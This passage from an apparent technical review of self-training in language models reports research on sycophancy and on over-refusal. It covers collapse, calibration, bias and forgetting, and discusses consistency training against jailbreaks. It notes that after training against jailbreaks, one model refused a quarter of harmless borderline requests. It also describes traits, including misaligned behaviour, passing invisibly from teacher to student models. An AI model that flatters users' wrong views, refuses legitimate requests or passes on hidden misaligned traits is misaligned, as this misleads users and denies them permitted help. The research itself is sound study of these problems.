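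The drop reported for Code Llama after one round may be Qwen2.5-Coder's. The one-round results give Code Llama starting scores of 45.1% on HumanEval and 23.8% on LiveCodeBench, but the multi-round comparison gives those scores for Qwen2.5-Coder and lists Code Llama at 32.8% and 4.5%.

Broken programs explain only part of the decline, since a program can compile and run without solving the task. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 89.8% of the training programs ran successfully with the compilation gate, compared with 33.4% without it. The model trained with the gate still lost more than three quarters of its original HumanEval score.

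Drift in overall diversity can't explain the decline either, because with 5,000 samples the formula predicts a loss of only 0.1% in five rounds. Memorisation is a more likely cause. Unless each training step used only one program, the 3,000 steps went through the 5,000 programs more than once, and each round then built on what the model had memorised in the previous one. A run with a single pass over the data would help test this.

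The self-gate that used "good" and "bad" ratings also became less useful over time. The model's ratings of its own programs rose while its benchmark scores fell. Song and colleagues prove that if a gate accepts everything the model writes with equal probability, the accepted programs have the same distribution as the ungated ones. Such a gate is equivalent to the constant reward in the zero-gradient argument. It changes how many samples the model needs to generate, but not what the model learns from them.

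### Random numbers that repeat

All these calculations assume that each round draws fresh random samples. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that ordinary sampling software can violate this assumption without anyone noticing. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses. When a user gives vLLM, a popular program for running language models, one seed for a batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers. If the next round uses the same seed, it reuses those numbers too.

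To choose a token, vLLM draws a positive random number for each token in the vocabulary, with an average of 1, and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. A token with probability p and random number x wins with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p),

averaged over the other tokens' random numbers. If p is 0.1 and x happens to be 0.05, the token wins 64% of the time. If x is 0.5, it wins only 1% of the time. Over all possible values of x the average is 10%, as it should be. But with a shared seed, x is the same for every prompt, so a lucky token appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. If training on them raises p to 0.3 and the same x returns, the token wins 89% of the time.

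Liu and Han had each model continue 4,200 short passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the results after a quality filter, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each round's data replaced the data from the round before. They measured diversity before training and after three rounds, as the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
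|---|---|---|
| One for all prompts, same every round | 98.1 → 15.2 | 98.3 → 5.1 |
| One for all prompts, new every round | 98.1 → 95.5 | 98.3 → 98.1 |
| One per prompt, same every round | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| One per prompt, new every round | 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.9 → 100.0 |

Diversity collapsed only when the same random numbers were both shared across samples and repeated across rounds. Sharing a seed without repeating it mainly increases drift. In a simplified model that Liu and Han analyse, a rare token's probability varies about as much with 2,100 samples that share a seed as with two independent samples. Repeating the seed makes that random error go in the same direction every round, which has an effect much like sharpening. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 prevented the collapse through six rounds, probably because random numbers have less influence when the model strongly prefers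 one token.

Some of the damage remained when Liu and Han took the StableLM-2-1.6B model from the first row and gave every prompt its own seed. Diversity recovered to 82%, but 46% of the texts still began with the phrase that had previously filled all of them.

Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in published work. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used one seeded configuration for batches of 64 identical prompts when training Gemma-2-27B. In one round of the data they released, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't estimate how much this affected the published conclusions, but earlier reports of very fast collapse are harder to interpret without knowing how the seeds were set.

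### Early signs of collapse

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which rare patterns fade while average performance looks stable. Common words dominate average loss, so improvement on them can hide a large drop in the range of patterns the model produces.

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), a China Mobile study unrelated to the Apple work, tried to detect this stage from the entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of texts. In the median of five runs, small models trained mostly on children's stories they had generated themselves had lost half their entropy by round 4. Perplexity reached five times its best value at a median of round 6. The fall in entropy came first in all five runs.

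A further experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text shows that the length of the warning depends on these thresholds. Zhang compared training with no added real text to training on a mixture containing 10% real text.

| Round | Entropy, no added real text | Perplexity, no added real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
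| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without added real text, entropy had already fallen by a quarter in round 2, when perplexity was at its best. This was a clearer warning than the one in round 4, when entropy first fell below half its original value. Perplexity didn't reach five times its best value until round 7, but it was already worse than at the start in round 4, so a stricter perplexity threshold would have detected the decline just as early.

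Low entropy can also be a false alarm. With 10% real text, entropy fell below half in round 2 but later recovered, and perplexity ended slightly better than it began. The trend over several rounds was therefore more informative than a single reading.

The problem is easier to repair when it is caught early. Zhang briefly trained models from different rounds of one children's-story run with 0.5% real data. Afterwards, perplexity was 64 for the model from round 2 and 124 for the one from round 8. With 10% real data and four times as many steps, all the models recovered to between 37 and 41. Zhang also built a controller that reduced the amount of synthetic data when warning signs appeared. It prevented collapse, with a final perplexity of 11.9, but holding the amount of synthetic data constant at the same average did slightly better, at 10.9.

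Entropy and counts of distinct phrases can miss other kinds of damage because they can't distinguish a wide range of good answers from nonsense. When Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed, five of their eight models changed slowly, but three became incoherent within three rounds. By then, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, contained long runs of symbols. Almost every four-word sequence was still unique, so the diversity score was nearly perfect. Perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2-large, did reveal the problem.

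## How do confidence, biases and earlier habits change?

A model can become more confident in its mistakes through self-training even if its accuracy stays the same. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model faces 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and assigns 60% probability to its preferred answer on every question. It prefers the right answer on 600 of them. Greedy self-labelling uses the preferred answer as the label for each question, so 400 labels are wrong. Training on each label raises the probability of the preferred answer, whether it is right or wrong.

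| Labels | Confidence after training | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| T = 0.5, one round | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| T = 0.5, three rounds | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| Greedy, stopping at 99% | 99% | 60% | 39 points |

The first row assumes that the model learns from the labels as a group. If it instead memorises one sampled label per question, its confidence on those questions approaches 100%, but its accuracy falls to 52%, because a sampled label is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4.

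A decoding temperature of about 11 would turn 99% back into 60%. This works only because every question started at 60%. If half had started at 90%, training could push both groups to 99%, and no single temperature could then return one group to 60% and the other to 90%. Self-training can therefore change the overall level of confidence, which is easy to correct, but it can also blur the difference between safe and doubtful answers, which is harder to correct.

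### Measured confidence

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured both effects over five rounds. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at T = 1 and top-p 0.95, then trained for two passes on everything it had written. The researchers tested it on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model already averaged 96% confidence with only 57% accuracy, so its confidence had little room to rise. The researchers therefore found the temperature that best calibrated the original model, about 10.5, and used the same temperature for the later models.

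On that scale, average confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one went from 71.1% to 70.4%, which is within noise. But on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, and where a user would be least likely to check the answer, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

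Sumit and colleagues then changed the sampling and the number of passes. The entropy figures are for the model's answers to the trivia questions, and the last column shows results from the multiple-choice test.

| Training data and passes | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, top-p 0.95, two passes | 79.5% | +4.9 points |
| Own answers, no truncation, two passes | 85.6% | +2.6 points |
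| Own answers, top-p 0.95, one pass | 94.4% | −1.7 points |
| Own answers, no truncation, one pass | 100.3% | −7.3 points |
| Half own answers, half reference answers, two passes | 131.3% | −19.0 points |

The second pass caused most of the sharpening. Training twice on half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but it kept only 88.1% of the entropy, so repetition matters as well as the amount of training. Truncation caused the rest. With top-p at 0.95, sampling always picks the top token when that token has at least 95% of the probability. This happened at 73% of sampling steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds, so truncation becomes more severe as the model sharpens.

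With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, but confidence on the multiple-choice questions fell by about 7 points. That argument doesn't cover those questions, because the training prompts never asked the model to choose a letter. The results for one and two passes without truncation each come from a single run.

Sumit and colleagues corrected most shifts in confidence without using the correct answers. They set the temperature so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. For every variant but one, this worked nearly as well as fitting the temperature to the correct answers. Adjusting the temperature can't restore the accuracy lost among the most confident answers.

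Many models probably start out overconfident, like this one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that overconfidence grew over the iterations of three self-improvement methods, and that calibrating the model afterwards removed much of the error.

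### Social bias

Suppose a model writes "she" in 70% of its biographies of nurses and "he" in the rest. Training it on its own samples, drawn at temperature T = 1 without truncation, keeps the share of "she" at 70% on average. If the model fully learns the samples in each round, training at T = 0.9 raises the share to 72% after one round and 81% after five, while one round at T = 1.6 lowers it to 63%. Training on greedy outputs raises it to 100%.

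Truncation removes the less likely word once the other word's probability passes a threshold. A top-p of 0.8 keeps both words when "she" has a probability of 70%, but removes "he" when "she" has 85%. If a temperature of 1.6 is applied first, the 85% falls to 75% and top-p keeps both words. By this arithmetic, the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for their Qwen instruct models would weaken such an association, though real biographies express gender in many more ways than one pronoun.

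In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed gender bias over five rounds of training. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote the training text for each later round at T = 0.9. In the "seeded" runs, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote about half the text. In the "few-shot" runs, it was given three human biographies and wrote a complete new one.

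In the bias test, the model read held-out human biographies and chose between two related professions for each one. The overall gap combines the differences between its accuracy on men and on women in each of 28 professions, with large differences counting most. Some runs continued from the latest model, and others restarted every round.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
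|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, continuing | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

More training on human text did not widen the gap, so the generated text is the likely cause. The model initially recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones, and this difference grew to 49.0 points after five seeded rounds, each continuing from the latest model. Every mistake on an attorney meant choosing "paralegal" instead, and these mistakes increasingly affected women. For nurses, the difference in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points.

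The association itself must have shifted, because the test counts only which profession the model ranks higher, and sharpening these choices alone wouldn't change that. Perhaps the model sometimes continued a woman's legal biography as if she were a paralegal and then learned from the result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Some biases shrank. In the few-shot run that continued from the latest model, the overall gap returned almost to its starting level, and the attorney gap fell from 43.8 points in round 2 to 0.2 in round 5. By then the model's accuracy on professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, and it scored 24.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which is about the score expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses treats men and women alike, so the smaller gaps are hardly an improvement. In the seeded run, the gap for rappers narrowed from 15.3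 to 5.3 points. The gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in a single round, so the figures for individual professions are noisy.

Other bias tests also gave conflicting results. In the seeded run that continued from the latest model, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the gender stereotype fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, while a score for unequal treatment of gendered phrases doubled.

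Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before the usual signs of model collapse. The first seeded round supports this, because the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Their perplexity evidence is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model's own text becomes easier to predict as it grows more uniform.

Bias can also fall because the model is less biased than the initial examples. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, over three generations of synthetic data. The bias tended towards a level that did not depend on the bias of the initial examples. It would therefore fall if those examples were heavily biased and rise if they were nearly neutral.

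### Sycophancy, falsehoods, refusals and style

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's view even when that view is wrong. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) measured it before and after self-training, as a control for their own method. They sampled GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to ordinary questions and general instructions at T = 1, then trained the model on those answers without checking them for correctness. To test for sycophancy, they added misleading cues to new questions. Most of the figures below show how many percentage points more often the model chose a wrong answer when the cue favoured it. The figures for "Are you sure?" show how often the model abandoned a right answer.

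| Misleading cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 |

Self-training reduced most of these effects but increased the influence of a written argument. The results are averages over eight training runs, so a single lucky run probably does not explain them. The zero-gradient argument does not explain the improvement either. Perhaps the training prompts contained no misleading cues, and practice on them strengthened the model's habit of answering from the question alone. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer models may respond differently.

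The same training made the model slightly less truthful. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy with examples in the prompt fell from 74% to 71%. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy across four question sets, including TruthfulQA, fell from 62.9% to 61.1%. Greedy labels might do more harm, because they would reinforce a misconception wherever it was the model's most likely answer.

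No before-and-after test of unselected self-training supports the following predictions about refusals and length. Suppose a model refuses one kind of borderline request 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time. Training it on its more common response to each kind would make it always refuse the first and never refuse the second, and its overall refusal rate could rise or fall. If the training prompts contain no such requests, the model isn't directly trained on refusing, so any change must come from the weights that all prompts share.

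Sharpening can make answers longer or shorter. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each paragraph, so its answers average ten paragraphs. If the other 90% belongs to a single next token, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of stopping to 1.2%, and the average rises to 82 paragraphs. If the 90% is spread evenly over ninety tokens, the same temperature raises the chance of stopping to 53%, and the average falls to about two.

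Researchers have measured some changes in style. Llama began to answer mathematics questions with blocks of code after the Apple training, and rhetorical questions disappeared from LLaMA-2's output over repeated rounds of training on its own text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model's outputs can also carry traits that a reader would never notice in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers and filtered out any output that contained anything else. A student model that started from the same weights trained on 10,000 of these lists without ever seeing the instruction. When the animal was a wolf, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's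 answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions.

Training on numbers could pass on a liking for wolves if, for example, a single weight affected both how often a model writes 7 and how much it likes wolves. Raising that weight in the teacher would produce more 7s. A student in which the weight has the same effects would learn to write more 7s by raising it, and would come to like wolves more as well. A student whose weights work differently could learn to write more 7s without liking wolves more.

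The general argument extends the zero-gradient identity. Let δ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let the teacher sample its labels y at T = 1. The student's average first step is then approximately proportional to

average of [δ · ∇log p(y)] ∇log p(y).

This step's component along δ is proportional to the average of [δ · ∇log p(y)]², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is along δ, whatever the labels are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for models that share their initial weights, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

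If the labels come from the unaltered model itself, δ and the average step are both zero, and there is no new trait to pick up. This fits the control runs by Tang and colleagues, in which students trained on the unaltered model's numbers did not acquire the animal preference.

A model could pick up new habits by training on the outputs of an altered copy of itself. For example, if someone fine-tunes a copy to flatter users and then has it write Python programs, the original could become more flattering by training on those programs. Repeated self-training can create the same situation when each round restarts from the original weights, because the labels come from a copy that earlier rounds have altered. Habits from those rounds could then pass into the fresh model through text about something else.

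Tang and colleagues also used small Pythia models to test how much the starting weights matter. They counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
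| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights make the transfer much stronger, but it can happen without them. In some cases, the frequencies of the numbers were enough to produce part of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

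It is less clear how easily this would happen in ordinary training. In the wolf experiment, the rate was only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the default instructions at test time. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapters (small matrices that training adds to a frozen model) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so adapters are not essential. Harmful traits can also transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student.

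### Protection against forgetting

Training on a new task often damages a model's older abilities, but training on the model's own text should do less damage than training on someone else's. The updates from its own samples at T = 1 cancel on average, while text by another author keeps pushing the model towards that author's habits. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, this push can also change how it answers unrelated questions.

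In the trivia experiment, the model's confidence moved 4.9 points away from calibration when it trained only on its own answers, and 19 points when half of those were replaced with reference answers. The reference answers had little effect on accuracy. For new tasks, *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) has the model rewrite the reference answers before training on them, and reports a smaller change in the weights and less forgetting.

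*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) measured how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forgot while learning three tasks. It compared SFT on a larger model's correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own fresh answers. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, which include two safety tests.

| New task | SFT on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
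|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for moving away from its original version, but removing this penalty made little difference in most runs. Both methods in the table use correctness checks, so their results don't show the effect of training on unselected answers.

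Forgetting depends on when the training text was generated as well as on who wrote it. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on correct answers that the original model had written, forgetting was still severe. It was mild or absent when they generated new answers at the start of each pass. Training on a fixed set keeps pushing the model towards particular answers even after it has learned the task, whereas newly generated answers change as the model does.

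A fixed set of self-generated answers can protect the behaviour it covers while leaving everything else unprotected. Thinking Machines used fixed chat answers to preserve chat ability, whereas Chen and colleagues trained only on the new task, so nothing in their data preserved other abilities. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The biography experiment shows a risk of relying on self-generated text alone. After five rounds of training on human biographies, the model's MMLU score fell from 44.4% to 34.6%. After one human round and four rounds on its own text, the score fell to 33.8% in the seeded run and 26.9% in the few-shot run. Restarting every round kept the score at about 39% with either kind of generated text.

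## What changes if the labels are written under a different prompt?

A model can answer a question under one prompt and then be trained to give the same answer under another. Even if nobody selects among the answers, they come from a different distribution than the model would produce under the training prompt, so the average update is no longer zero.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.8, but only 0.4 when the user adds a hint in favour of the wrong answer. If we sample answers to the plain question and train the model to give them when the hint is present, the target probabilities for the right and wrong answers are (0.8, 0.2) and the model's current ones are (0.4, 0.6). The average push is therefore +0.4 on the right answer's score and −0.4 on the wrong one's. Answers sampled with the hint would give no push on average. Weighting them by a reward of 2 for the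 right answer and 1/3 for the wrong one would have the same effect as training on the plain-question answers.

A fifth of these labels are wrong, and the training treats them the same as the correct ones. The training signal comes entirely from the difference between the model's answers under the two prompts. If the user had hinted at the right answer and raised its probability to 0.95, the same procedure would lower it back to 0.8. This training teaches the model to ignore hints, which helps only if the model does better without them.

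### From context distillation to consistency training

The first versions for language models gave the extra text to the copy that wrote the labels. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a long prompt of example conversations, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. They called this context distillation. A year later, Snell, Klein and Zhong gave a model detailed instructions and had it write out its reasoning before answering, then trained it to give the final answers directly. In both cases the extra text improved the labels, and training removed the need to supply it every time.

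Consistency training adds the extra text to the student's prompt instead of the prompt used to write the labels. The model answers a clean prompt, and the student is trained to give the same answer when the prompt also contains text that would normally make its answer worse. The loss is the usual SFT loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the answer to the clean prompt and x is the altered prompt.

Chua and colleagues built their bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) this way. They collected 10,000 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to multiple-choice questions, half of them with written-out reasoning, then inserted a user's suggested answer into each question. They picked the suggestion at random, so it was sometimes right and the training did not encourage the model to contradict users. They also mixed in 10,000 of the model's own answers to general instructions.

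The control is the run described earlier, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on its own answers with the prompt unchanged. It used the same data mixture and number of tokens as BCT, so comparing the two isolates the effect of changing the prompt. The figures are again percentage points of extra wrong answers or, for "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, how often the model changed its answer.

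| Misleading cue | Before | Own answers, prompt unchanged | Own answers, hint added (BCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrong answer in an earlier example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two answers to compare swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
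| Average of eight cues absent from training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The control accounts for 7 of the 20 points of improvement on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 on the eight other cues. Without the control, a reader would overestimate the changed prompt's effect by about 50%. When the cue was the order of two answers, BCT did no better than the control. Every version of that prompt puts the answers in some order, so there is no clean prompt to label from.

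BCT also reduced errors that are hard to spot. On MMLU, the share of responses that argued coherently for the answer the cue favoured fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. But training with a single phrasing of the cue instead of 64 paraphrases cut the average improvement on new cues from 37% to 20%.

The side effects were small. Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, to 61.5%, much as it did in the control, so the loss probably comes from further fine-tuning in general. Instruction-following scores held steady, but fell slightly when Chua and colleagues left out the general-instruction answers. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, apparently because the model had learned to ignore some text it should have used.

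### Newer models and jailbreaks

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. After training, Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and rose from 86.0% to 89.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. When they trained Gemini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's old answers instead, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. This is a strong argument for training on the model's own answers, at least over those of a much weaker model.

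A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as a role-play, so that the model answers something it would refuse if asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues trained models to respond to the disguised request as they had to the plain one. They also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which uses no label text and trains the model's activations on the disguised prompt to be closer to those on the plain prompt. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in percent. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain disguised harmful requests, and XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful.

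| Training | Harmful answered, ClearHarm | Harmful answered, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Own answers (BCT) | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Activations (ACT) | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. There were only 105 of these requests. They were deliberately awkward, so the rate for ordinary users would be much lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in answers to harmless requests would fix this, but they didn't test it.

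Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data, keeping only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples. Every label was therefore a refusal, and the model may have partly learned just to refuse more. They needed a filter like this because a model that answers the plain request would otherwise learn to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

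Their comparisons also lack the run that made the GPT-3.5 results so informative. Their "control" is the untrained model, and they did not train a model on the same refusals with the plain prompts left unchanged. Such a run would help separate the effect of the disguise from a general shift towards refusing.

### Showing the labelling copy a solution

On-policy self-distillation gives the labelling copy information that the student doesn't have, such as a worked solution or the output of failed tests. The student first writes an answer to the plain problem. The labelling copy then reads the problem, the extra information and the student's answer, and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these. The method is called "on-policy" because the labels apply to text the student has just written.

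*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it ends the range at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the labelling copy gives the "+ 1" a low probability. Suppose the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the labelling copy gives it 0.1. The signal for that token is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while tokens to which both give the same probability get a signal of zero.

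GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, is much less specific. It samples a group of answers to each problem, and in its simplest form the signal for every token is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If one answer in four passes, each of its tokens gets +0.75 and every token in the other three gets −0.25, including the harmless ones. If none passes, every token's signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

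All the student's answers enter training, and nobody discards the bad ones. But if the labelling copy saw nothing extra, its probabilities would equal the student's and the loss would be zero at every token. Whatever the method teaches must come from the difference between the prompts, so a reference solution or a test result is outside information even though it never selects an answer. (The model's own majority answer could take its place, which would keep the information internal.)

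Two versions have attracted most of the attention. Zhao and colleagues (2026) call theirs on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which is also the general name for the approach. The labelling copy's prompt includes a reference solution from the dataset. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, the prompt includes error messages and failed tests, plus a successful attempt from the same group if there is one. Finding that attempt requires a verifier, so SDPO does involve selection, but of what the labelling copy reads.

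In the original results, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only test output as feedback, 42.6% with only successful attempts and 48.3% with both. On held-out questions in science and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

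Hübotter and colleagues then tried SDPO on one problem at a time, using problems so hard that the original model solved fewer than 3% of them in 64 attempts. The model updated its weights after each failure, which amounts to context distillation of its history of mistakes. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success. GRPO can't start learning from such a problem until an attempt passes.

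### SDPO on problems it has not seen

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues re-examined both methods in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* They reproduced SDPO's early lead over GRPO on coding. But Hübotter and colleagues had trained on all 131 LiveCodeBench problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated on the same problems with the full set. Their score therefore doesn't show whether the model can solve new problems, only whether its programs pass new tests on problems it trained on.

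Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into halves and trained on one of them. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

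SDPO improved a great deal on its training problems but not on new ones. It also produced fewer distinct solutions per training problem than GRPO did, which suggests memorisation. Memorising is easier here than in the original set-up because there are only about 65 training problems, but GRPO trained on the same problems and still generalised. Each new problem counts for about 1.5 points of the score, so the small SDPO changes on the Qwen models could be noise, but the loss on Olmo is too large to be noise.

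SDPO's early lead didn't always last either. At 80 steps, roughly where Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods, SDPO was ahead on the training problems for all three models, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps.

In the re-examination, SDPO and GRPO performed about equally in science and tool use when tested on the subject used for training, reaching 66.1% and 67.0% respectively, up from 49.6%. SDPO still led clearly in chemistry, and GRPO led in tool use. But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

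Hübotter and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern for forgetting. After training on code, their SDPO model averaged 42.4% on general tests and their GRPO model 41.8%, down from 43.5% before training. The gap between the two models is small, and the tests covered following instructions and broad knowledge rather than neighbouring sciences. Both findings can be true, but SDPO's protection against forgetting evidently depends on the task.

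### OPSD and the thinking mode

The second difference between OPSD's labelling copy and the student is that the labelling copy has thinking switched on and the student has it switched off. With thinking on, Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering. An empty reasoning section at the start of the reply switches them to answering directly. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues got their largest gains from pairing the two modes this way.

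Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two differences separately. They gave the labelling copy the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. The figures are Qwen3-8B's average percentage scores on three mathematics competitions.

| Labelling copy | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking on, right solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
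| Thinking on, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking on, another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Thinking off, right solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Thinking off, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 64.9 | 19.1 |

When tested with thinking on, every trained version gained about two points, including the one whose labels came from a copy that had no solution and had thinking turned off. Adhinarta and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each version, which may explain some of the gain.

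When the model being trained has thinking off, the large gains appear only if the labelling copy has thinking on. The labelling copy doesn't need to see the solution, and the best result came when it saw none. That version uses no outside information except the problems. It is context distillation in which the "context" is the setting that turns thinking on.

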